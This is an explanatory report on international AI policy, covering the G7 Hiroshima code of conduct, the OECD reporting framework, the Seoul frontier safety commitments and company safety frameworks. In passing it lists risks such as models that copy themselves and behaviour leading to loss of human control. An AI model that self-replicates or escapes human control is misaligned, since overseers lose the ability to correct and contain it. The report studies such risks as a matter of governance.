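# First international policy goals for foundation models and generative AI, and the order in which to pursue them

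## What the goals are, who agrees them and how they bind

International AI policy consists of the rules, promises and procedures that governments agree with one another, and sometimes with companies, for building and using artificial intelligence. Since 2023 much of it has dealt with foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks, and with generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code. Governments have mostly pursued limited goals one at a time, including a code of conduct for developers, a shared scientific report, joint tests of models, labels on generated content, human control over nuclear weapons, and a line of communication for AI emergencies.

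A company in one country can release a model that people in a hundred others use the same day, so no single government's rules cover the whole problem. Agreements between governments reach across borders, but they come slowly. The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2026 none of the signatories had ratified it, or formally accepted its duties. The European Union was the first to do so, on 15 May 2026, some twenty months after the opening (Council of Europe, 2026). AI development moves faster. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones, and the quickest construction of a leading-edge data centre so far at around four months. On those numbers, China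 would have reached the level American models had when the convention opened more than a year before the first ratification.

Domestic law has the same problem. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, so legislators had to add rules on general-purpose models. Diplomats who want an agreement sooner can settle for a less ambitious one, but they then have to decide which small goal to pursue first and whether reaching it would make a stricter agreement more likely.

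### Four overlapping names for models

Meta's Llama is a foundation model: Meta trains it, and other firms adapt it into customer-service assistants, translation tools or coding aids. European law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for much the same thing. The model behind ChatGPT is general-purpose because it can draft a letter, explain a tax form and find the error in a program. The term "generative AI" describes systems by what they produce. It covers image generators such as Midjourney, but not a hospital program that only marks suspected tumours on a scan.

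A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but was no longer one well before 2026, because more capable models had been released. Lawmakers who want to single out frontier models therefore need a cutoff they can change. Several have chosen a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which special duties apply.

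The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, according to Axios (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In documents from these two governments, the term can therefore mean AI of any kind, although elsewhere it usually means a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human.

### Who makes the agreements

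The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. It has no process for making treaties and works through leaders' statements. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly wealthy states, produces definitions, statistics and recommendations. Its 2019 Recommendation on AI was the first intergovernmental document on the subject.

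The United Nations has the widest membership, with 193 states, and acts on AI through General Assembly resolutions and agencies such as UNESCO. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. It drafts treaties that non-member states can join, and Canada and Japan have signed its AI convention.

The AI summits have a different host each time. They were held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Standards organisations such as ISO and the IEC write detailed technical and management specifications, largely through committees of experts from industry and national standards bodies.

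### What it costs to break each kind of agreement

Declarations are among the least binding instruments. They record shared aims, and the OECD and UNESCO recommendations are legally similar. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that these recommendations address governments rather than companies and carry political weight but no legal duty. A government that ignores a declaration or recommendation risks criticism from its partners, but the wording is often too vague for a government to clearly break. For example, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump said it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but added that the two had not gone into the definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

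A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or company with no legal penalty for breaking it. It tends to be more specific than a declaration, and it usually comes from the party that has to act. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines the promises that companies made at the White House in July 2023 and at the Seoul summit, together with the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies define the risks, select the tests and can revise their promises on their own, and no institution can compel them to delay or withdraw a model. The remaining pressure comes from customers, investors and public opinion, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists as the possible forces behind industry self-regulation. That pressure is real, but a company that expects to break a promise can rewrite it first.

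Technical standards are also voluntary in themselves. No one has to follow ISO/IEC 42001, for example, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The consequences of not following a standard come from third parties. A certifier can withdraw a certificate, and a buyer who requires the certificate can go elsewhere. Where a law accepts a standard as evidence of compliance, a firm that ignores the standard must prove compliance in some more laborious way.

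Confidence-building measures are limited steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that lower the risk of misunderstanding between rivals. The American and Chinese plan for a dialogue and an incident channel is one example. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was meant to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government can break such a measure just by staying silent when it should have called. The other side cannot go to court, but it can stop sending its own notices, and it will trust the next message less, perhaps when trust matters a great deal. But someone first has to notice the breach, and when the two governments announced the channel, Berkowitz reported, it was unclear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would tell the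 other. Legally, such a measure may have no more force than a declaration, but it ranks higher here because states agree to do a particular thing for each other.

Treaties are the usual form of binding agreement, and among the strongest. A state that signs a treaty must also ratify it to become a party, and usually a minimum number of states must ratify before any of them has duties. The Council of Europe convention requires five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states, as Wahl notes in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

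Once a treaty is in force, other parties can answer a breach with protests, sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. These tools work poorly against the strongest states. Finke considers a hypothetical treaty in which NATO members and China cap the computation used to train a model, and expects that the great powers would face only minor material consequences for breaking it. Their main reason to comply would be reputation, which is also what holds a company to a voluntary promise. Unlike a company that breaks such a promise, however, a state that breaks a treaty breaks the law, and it cannot quietly rewrite the text on its own.

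The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also sets rules for leaving a treaty. A state may withdraw as the treaty's own terms provide or with the consent of all parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state may also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, it removes an essential basis of their consent, and it radically transforms the duties they have yet to perform. Finke thinks the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories in AI might be such a change. For an AI treaty, Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, based on how fast a rival could build a data centre. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study by Koremenos and Nau required longer notice.

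The EU's AI Act matters to many of the cases but does not fit on this scale, because it is a regulation, a form of EU law that binds companies and individuals directly and that people can invoke in national courts. It also applies to providers outside the EU when their systems affect people inside it. Providers of general-purpose models that break the Act can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a more concrete penalty than most treaties set.

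### Breadth and depth

Legal force is a poor guide to how much an agreement accomplishes. More useful measures are its breadth, which is how many parties it has, and its depth, which is how much it makes them change their behaviour.

Nearly every state, 193 in all, has adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, but it asks only for voluntary measures. The AI Act covers 27 member states and goes much deeper. The Council of Europe convention is binding, but according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), its provisions on risk concern AI systems in general, and the eight jurisdictions in the study that negotiated or signed it gained no duty aimed at general-purpose models. A treaty can therefore demand less on foundation models than a company's own promise does.

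Breadth and depth often pull against each other. The more governments have to consent, the more of them can strike out a demanding clause.

### Four questions for every case

1. Did the parties agree a text? After the Shenzhen meeting Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version is a good deal narrower. Only a joint text could settle which one the leaders accepted.
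2. Did behaviour change? The comparison has to be with what the parties would have done anyway. A company that promises to publish a safety policy, having already published one, complies perfectly and changes nothing.
3. Can an outsider check? Verification means checking by methods that do not rest on a party's word alone. A company's report on its own conduct is useful information, but it becomes verification only when someone else can test it.
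4. Did a follow-on agreement result? A follow-on agreement is a later one, wider or stricter, that reuses the text, institution or method of an earlier one.

Answering one of these questions well does little to answer the others. For example, governments can agree a carefully worded text even if no one can check whether it is followed, and companies can change their practices in response to a statement that is too vague to enforce.

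### When one agreement leads to another

The last question is the hardest to answer, because when one agreement follows another, that does not prove the first caused the second. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Trump and Xi agreed, on Bessent's account, to something wider about military decisions. In between, the United States had changed president and AI had become far more capable, and either change might have produced the second agreement without the first. A shock such as a serious accident can also lead to an agreement, by making governments suddenly willing to sign what they had refused for years. The governments most eager for strict rules are also likely to join the weak early agreements, so the same motive may explain both the early agreements and any stricter ones that follow.

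Three kinds of evidence make a link more credible. The first is reused text. According to the study of twenty jurisdictions, the Council of Europe convention takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD's wording, and drafters do not arrive at the same definition by chance. The second is institutional continuity, where the same secretariat, expert group or reporting procedure takes on a larger task. The third and best is testimony from negotiators, particularly if they can name a dispute that the earlier agreement had already settled. This testimony should still be discounted somewhat, because people who worked on the first agreement like to think it mattered.

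The OECD's 2019 Recommendation shows how much shared wording can establish about an agreement's influence. The G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, adopted AI principles drawn from it in June 2019, a month after the OECD acted. The G20 principles use the same text and cover a wider circle of states, so they count as a follow-on agreement, though they are no stricter. The short interval also makes another cause unlikely. The Council of Europe convention borrowed the OECD's definition, which again shows descent, and it is legally stricter than the Recommendation. But it came five years later, after chatbots had reached the public, so it could have had other causes. The OECD's work probably saved the negotiators an argument about definitions, but shared wording cannot show whether they would have failed to reach a convention without it.

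A later agreement counts as a follow-on if it is wider or stricter than the earlier one and carries over text, an institution or a method from it. The earlier agreement counts as its cause only if there is also reason to think that, without it, the follow-on would have been delayed, covered less or never been made.

Between May 2023 and November 2026 these were the main steps:

| Date | Step | Who acted | Form |
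|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hiroshima process on generative AI begins | G7 | Declaration |
| October 2023 | Code of conduct for developers | G7 | Voluntary code |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration and plan for a shared scientific report | Governments at the first AI summit | Declaration |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies, at the Seoul summit | Voluntary commitment |
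| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | EU | Regulation |
| September 2024 | Convention on AI opens for signature | Council of Europe | Treaty |
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | United States and China | Leaders' statement |
| November 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes first meets | Government testing bodies | Technical cooperation |
| January 2025 | First full International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with government backing | Scientific report |
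| February 2025 | Reporting framework for the G7 code | OECD | Voluntary reporting |
| May 2025 | Take It Down Act on sexual deepfakes | United States | National law |
| August 2025 | Scientific panel and global dialogue on AI | UN General Assembly | Resolution |
| September 2025 | Labelling rules for generated content take effect | China | National rules |
| September 2025 | Call for red lines, uses or behaviours of AI to forbid everywhere | Scientists and public figures | Appeal to governments |
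| May 2026 | Ratification of the Council of Europe convention | EU | Treaty ratification |
| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Confidence-building measure |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | United States and China | Leaders' understanding, as US officials describe it |

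## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD reporting framework

The G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. On 30 October they announced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, according to National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023).

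The main step in between came on 7 September, when the digital ministers promised to write principles for organisations that develop, deploy or use advanced AI, "in particular foundation models and generative AI" (quoted in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023). They already had one principle in mind, that companies should publicly report what their models can and cannot do. When the G7 (2023) leaders welcomed the finished documents, they promised to keep them under review. The ministers endorsed the whole package on 1 December. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call it the first AI policy package that the group's democratic leaders had agreed on.

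### Why five months were enough

Only seven governments and the EU had to agree to the code, and much of its content already existed. All seven governments had adopted the OECD's 2019 Recommendation, which the drafters built on. The drafters could also draw on the promises AI developers made to the White House in July 2023. Inflection AI, one of those developers, welcomed the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, saying that it built on those promises and extended them beyond the United States.

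The text also required very few concessions from the governments. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* left each jurisdiction free to implement the actions in its own way, and described the code as guidance for companies while governments worked on more lasting rules. The EU could therefore continue negotiating its AI Act, and the United States could continue without a comparable law.

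It probably also helped that China had no part in the talks, that the governments set no penalties, and that the code contains almost no numbers. The code covers "the most advanced AI systems" without a compute threshold or any other cutoff, and it sets no deadlines and no level of risk at which a company must stop.

The G7 did not collect signatures either. Companies "may endorse" the code, but for more than a year few did so formally, and it was mainly an agreement among governments about what companies ought to do. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) noted in February 2024 that companies had not acceded to the code because they had commitments at the national level. At the end of 2024, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) found that the companies behind the Seoul safety commitments had still not explicitly endorsed it.

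### Which of the eleven actions can an outsider check?

The code has eleven actions, which fall into six groups.

| Actions | What companies should do | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: testing and monitoring | Test models before and after release, partly with outside experts, and fix the weaknesses they find | Whether the company publishes results, but not whether the tests were good enough |
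| 3–5: disclosure | Publish a report on every significant new release, share information on incidents, disclose risk policies | Whether the documents exist and what they cover; private sharing stays out of sight |
| 6: security | Protect model weights, servers and data from outsiders and from disloyal staff | Very little without an inspection |
| 7: provenance | Mark AI-generated content where this is technically feasible | A good deal, by testing the model's output |
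| 8–9: research and global challenges | Give priority to safety research and to problems such as climate and health | Very little, because the code has no baseline or budget share |
| 10–11: standards and data | Support technical standards, protect personal data and intellectual property | Work on standards is partly visible; training data mostly is not |

Action 3 is the easiest to check. Under it, a company should publish a transparency report with each significant release, covering safety evaluations, the model's limitations, its effects on society and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Anyone can check whether the report exists and covers those four subjects, but the company decides which releases are significant. The code also calls for only modest detail. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* compared government policies with 100 specific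 indicators of transparency and matched the G7 code to 12 of them and Canada's voluntary code to 9.

The testing duties are much softer. Under action 1, companies commit to "devote attention" to a list of risks "as appropriate". The risks are serious and include help with biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. But a company could say it had devoted attention to self-replication after considering it briefly and dismissing it.

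Compliance is even harder to check for security. The code says companies should make their cybersecurity "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". Two developers with similar models could spend very different sums, and each could defend its budget as appropriate. Companies also have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, so they could not publish full proof of compliance. An inspector with access to the site could judge whether the security was appropriate, but the G7 did not provide for inspectors.

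The code's strictest provision, which is not one of the eleven actions, is that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Taken literally, this would rule out some products. But the G7 appointed nobody to decide when a risk is substantial, so in practice each company decides for itself.

### How a company files a report

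The governments knew that the code included no checks on compliance, and they promised in the text to develop monitoring tools with the OECD. They followed this up in the Trento Declaration of March 2024, under Italy's presidency. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) records that the G7's digital working group then called on the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies applied the code. The OECD piloted a questionnaire in mid-2024 and launched it at the French AI summit in February 2025, according to its *Shaping trustworthy AI*. Thirteen companies pledged to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*.

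The rules in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describe the procedure:

1. An organisation based in an eligible jurisdiction fills in the questionnaire. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the original subjects as risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and the advancement of human and global interests.
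2. The organisation must answer every question and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
3. The OECD's staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has left no question blank and that its links work. They may ask for supporting material that will stay private, but they do not assess whether the answers are true or the practices adequate.
4. The OECD publishes the answers in full and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process. The listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.
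5. The organisation files again within twelve months.

OECD analysts publish a general review of the companies' answers, and customers, journalists and researchers can read the individual answers themselves. No official is responsible for telling a particular company that its answer is poor.

The only consequence for a company that never files a report is that it is not listed. The OECD may delist a company that submits nothing for more than a year after filing, or that ignores a request for further information. It may also delist a company found to have given inaccurate information or acted contrary to its report. This is the only rule that covers a company's actual conduct, and because the OECD does not verify the answers, an outsider would normally have to discover the breach.

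### Who reports and who stays away

The first round produced 25 reports. The OECD published 19 of them in April 2025, announcing them in *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the other six followed between May and December. In May 2026 it released version 2.0 of the framework, which also invites reports from organisations that deploy AI or provide it to others. The OECD lists 35 reports in the second round so far, 31 published on 2 October 2026 and four in November.

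That is a rise of 40%, mostly among organisations that do not build frontier models. More than half of the second-round reporters are new, including RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. Ten of the 35 are French, up from none in the first round, perhaps because France held the G7 presidency in 2026. Among better-known developers of large models, Cohere joined, while Amazon and the Israeli company AI21 have not filed again.

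Meta, xAI, Mistral and all Chinese developers are absent from both rounds, so the list leaves out some of the main suppliers of models that anyone can download and adapt. Amazon pledged in February 2025 to take part but did not file until the end of October, more than six months after the first deadline. By the end of November 2026 it had not filed again, and its report was thirteen months old, which is already grounds for delisting.

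### What the reports reveal

The OECD reviewed the early reports in September 2025. According to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), it concluded that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate them. The review relied on the organisations' own accounts, so it can show how many organisations claim a practice but not how well the practice works.

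Outside reviewers were less positive. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), Bogen and colleagues examined first-round reports from 24 organisations and found the answers high-level, inconsistent in scope, and difficult to compare or verify. *Unmitigated?*, an exploratory analysis of the measures that large companies say they take against AI risks, notes improvements in version 2.0 but points out that the questionnaire still does not require organisations to name the risks they face or state which measure addresses which risk.

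If a company reports its safety measures without the risks they address, a reader cannot tell whether it has missed something important. For example, one company might report that it red-teams its models and restricts access to their weights, and another that it filters training data and pays outsiders to find flaws. *Unmitigated?* recommends questions that tie each measure to a risk, and points to the AI risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, which divides the work into 72 specific practices. Reports that followed a fixed list like this would be much easier to compare, although companies would still be reporting on themselves.

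Supporters of the framework argue that a common set of questions would let developers explain their safety testing once. A developer that sells in Canada, Japan and Europe may otherwise have to explain it to each government in a different format. The OECD has also aligned the questions with several other risk management systems. Avoiding repeated work matters most to small firms, which have few people to fill in forms. According to IT-Online, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said that the streamlined version 2.0 would particularly help small and medium-sized enterprises.

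So far the framework saves developers only a limited amount of work because, as the OECD warns, taking part does not count as complying with any other framework. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice can copy paragraphs from its Hiroshima report, but it still has to satisfy the European regulator separately. The framework would save a lot of work only if governments agreed to accept the same report, and they would have little reason to accept one that nobody had checked. The argument from convenience therefore depends on the verification that its opponents want.

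Even unchecked reports have some value, because employees, customers and journalists can hold a company to the description of its practices that it signed off and published. This benefit is small while the answers stay general, since a vague statement is hard to contradict.

There is no good evidence that the code has led any company to delay a model or spend more on securing one. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* notes that participants described several internal benefits from preparing their reports. This is plausible, since departments have to compare notes to answer a questionnaire that covers security, governance and research, and may find a gap in the process. But the participants were volunteers, and the ministry that published their accounts had helped to create the framework. The best-known participants had also made similar promises to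 the White House before the code existed, so they might well have done the same things without it. The most likely effect is that companies have documented and organized more of what they were already doing.

The G7 Research Group's (2026) high compliance scores for the G7 on AI do not fill this gap, because they measure whether governments keep their own promises. The group, based at the University of Toronto, puts compliance with the G7's AI commitments at 74% overall, and compliance with the digital commitments of the 2025 Kananaskis summit at 91%. But a government can keep a promise to support the Hiroshima process while companies change nothing.

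It is much clearer that the reporting framework grew out of the code. The governments promised monitoring in the code, asked the OECD for it five months later, and received a questionnaire built around the same eleven actions, as OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains. The framework is voluntary, like the code, but slightly stricter, because those who join have to answer every question each year. It therefore counts as a follow-on agreement, and it would hardly have taken this form without the code.

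### More supporters, and a dispute over access, in 2026

In May 2024, Japan started a Friends Group for governments outside the G7. By August 2026 it had 70 members (69 countries and the EU), according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). A parallel community of companies and other organisations had 52 members in October. This breadth is impressive for a process that began with eight parties, but joining requires little of new members. A government joins by supporting the spirit of the process, and no company in its territory has to file anything.

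The G7 digital ministers (2026), meeting in Paris on 29 May, commended the revised reporting framework as "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing risk assessment methods closer together. They also agreed to start discussing how to make those methods easier to compare and welcomed an action plan for the process published in March, but none of this added a duty for companies.

Two weeks later, the agenda shifted to access to US models. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) describes the order as an instruction to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's advanced models. On either account, the other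 G7 members learned that the US government could suddenly cut off their access.

The leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June and discussed a way around this. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, might receive access to American frontier models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined a working session on the last day, and President Macron said he expected progress on access within weeks.

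The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) includes none of this, and does not mention trusted partners or the Hiroshima process. In its one paragraph on frontier AI, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to study the opportunities and risks, and a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". Unlike the code, which relies on companies describing their safety practices publicly, a trusted-partner scheme would give selected allies access they badly want. That access could be a useful incentive if the United States made it depend on safety rules, but the reports from Evian mention no such condition.

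On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to foreign counterparts about a new organisation for AI safety, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, and France, as host, issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. Such a statement is the host's account of a meeting and carries less weight than a declaration that all the members adopt.

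Japan's communications ministry published a provisional translation of the statement, and 春夏冬 sets out that translation in detail. The statement covers misuse in cyberattacks and in work on chemical, biological and radiological weapons, as well as unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. The ministers discussed steps that developers could take at every stage, including before they put a model on the market. The chair recorded a need for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. The statement points to existing bodies and tools for the practical work, including the Hiroshima reporting framework.

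The ministers considered several options, and the closest to a new institution was a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's response, including when a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI affects several fields at once. Four separate G7 channels, run by digital ministries, cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries, would currently handle such an event. The ministers did not decide to create the group. The United States takes over the G7 presidency from France in 2027, so the choice will probably depend on the US government.

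Some governments have gone ahead without waiting for the whole G7. On 9 November, six heads of state or government, ten companies and four civil-society groups signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with results in a standard format and "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The declaration credits the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and several later meetings with laying the groundwork. The OECD's reports lack outside evaluation, and Mistral, which has never filed an OECD report, signed the declaration. But the common framework does not exist yet, and Canada and France were the only G7 members that had signed when the declaration came out.

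## The safety commitments companies made in Seoul and their path into law

The G7 code left each company to decide which risks were too great. The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, led to a more specific request that companies write down in advance which risks they would refuse to take.

At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Getting the United States and China to accept the same sentence about catastrophic harm was an achievement, but an easier one because the declaration required nothing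 specific of anyone. The governments assigned developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to the International AI Safety Report, and to write national policies that could differ between countries.

On the second day a smaller group took up model testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not China. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that the same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit. So from the start, the group doing practical work was smaller than the group making general statements.

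### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Four more joined later.

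The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight commitments, and the first four contain most of the substance:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before releasing it.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduces it, and explain how the company chose them.
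3. Describe the safeguards that will keep risks within those thresholds.
4. Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework covering all this by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Few voluntary AI commitments have called for a specific document by a set date. Because this one did, it was possible to identify a company that had done nothing.

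The promises were much looser on substance. Companies would set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". Outsiders should be able to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, but the signatories appointed nobody to do it. They also reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly.

To fill part of this gap, 27 countries and the EU, again without China, agreed on 22 May to aim for shared risk thresholds before the French summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. They made little progress. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the discussions in Paris, still lists as open questions how to measure each kind of threshold and what to do when a model crosses one. The companies therefore used their own thresholds.

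### How a framework works: OpenAI and biological weapons

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a typical example. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, quotes its main provisions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and compares them with those of eleven other companies. The framework's procedure for biological and chemical weapons has four steps.

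1. **Threshold.** A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention.
2. **Test.** Evaluators try to draw out everything the model can do. A model that does badly on a careless test might do far better for a determined user.
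3. **Safeguard.** At High, OpenAI requires effective safeguards before release and security controls during development. At Critical, it requires safeguards during development too, even if it has no plans to release the model.
4. **Decision.** OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises, but the company's leaders can override it, a power that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends removing.

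A company that follows this procedure will notice things it might otherwise have missed, but much depends on how it interprets "meaningful" and "sufficiently". Suppose novices complete 40% of the steps in a laboratory protocol without the model and 60% with it. Teams could reasonably disagree about whether that is meaningful help or a modest improvement, and the launch date may depend on which team is right.

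Other frameworks leave out whole steps. All twelve in METR's comparison describe safeguards for release, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release and eight give conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework, for example, has no such capability thresholds, although they were central to the Seoul promise. It also excludes nuclear risks and self-replicating models because Cohere considers research on them still immature.

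### Who published, and what reviewers made of it

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, name six that had not: Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung appear in neither group. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the commitments.

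A count taken ten months after the deadline makes late companies look better than it should. xAI, for example, released its final framework only in August 2025 and dropped the specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework included a promise to share evaluation results. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

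Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

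These scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But the reviewers also calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve already had on each criterion. The typical framework therefore scores well below what existing practices would allow. The weakest area was risk analysis. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, although the Seoul commitments had asked for something close to this.

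The scores measure only what companies document, so a careful company that writes little down would score below a careless one with a good drafting team. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the largest models, also assesses conduct. For its summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), no company did better than a C+. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute's views may make its panel strict, but the order at the top is much the same as SaferAI's.

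The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a red line, a more serious problem than low grades. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in the third version of its policy, in February 2026.

A reasonable argument for such a condition is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, and then the pause makes nobody safer. But if every company waits for the others, none stops, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. Both arguments favour a rule that binds all developers at once. The Seoul commitments cannot do that, and a company can even weaken its framework and, if it gives its reasons, argue that it has kept its commitments.

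### Three legal texts compared

Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have since taken up the idea of a safety framework.

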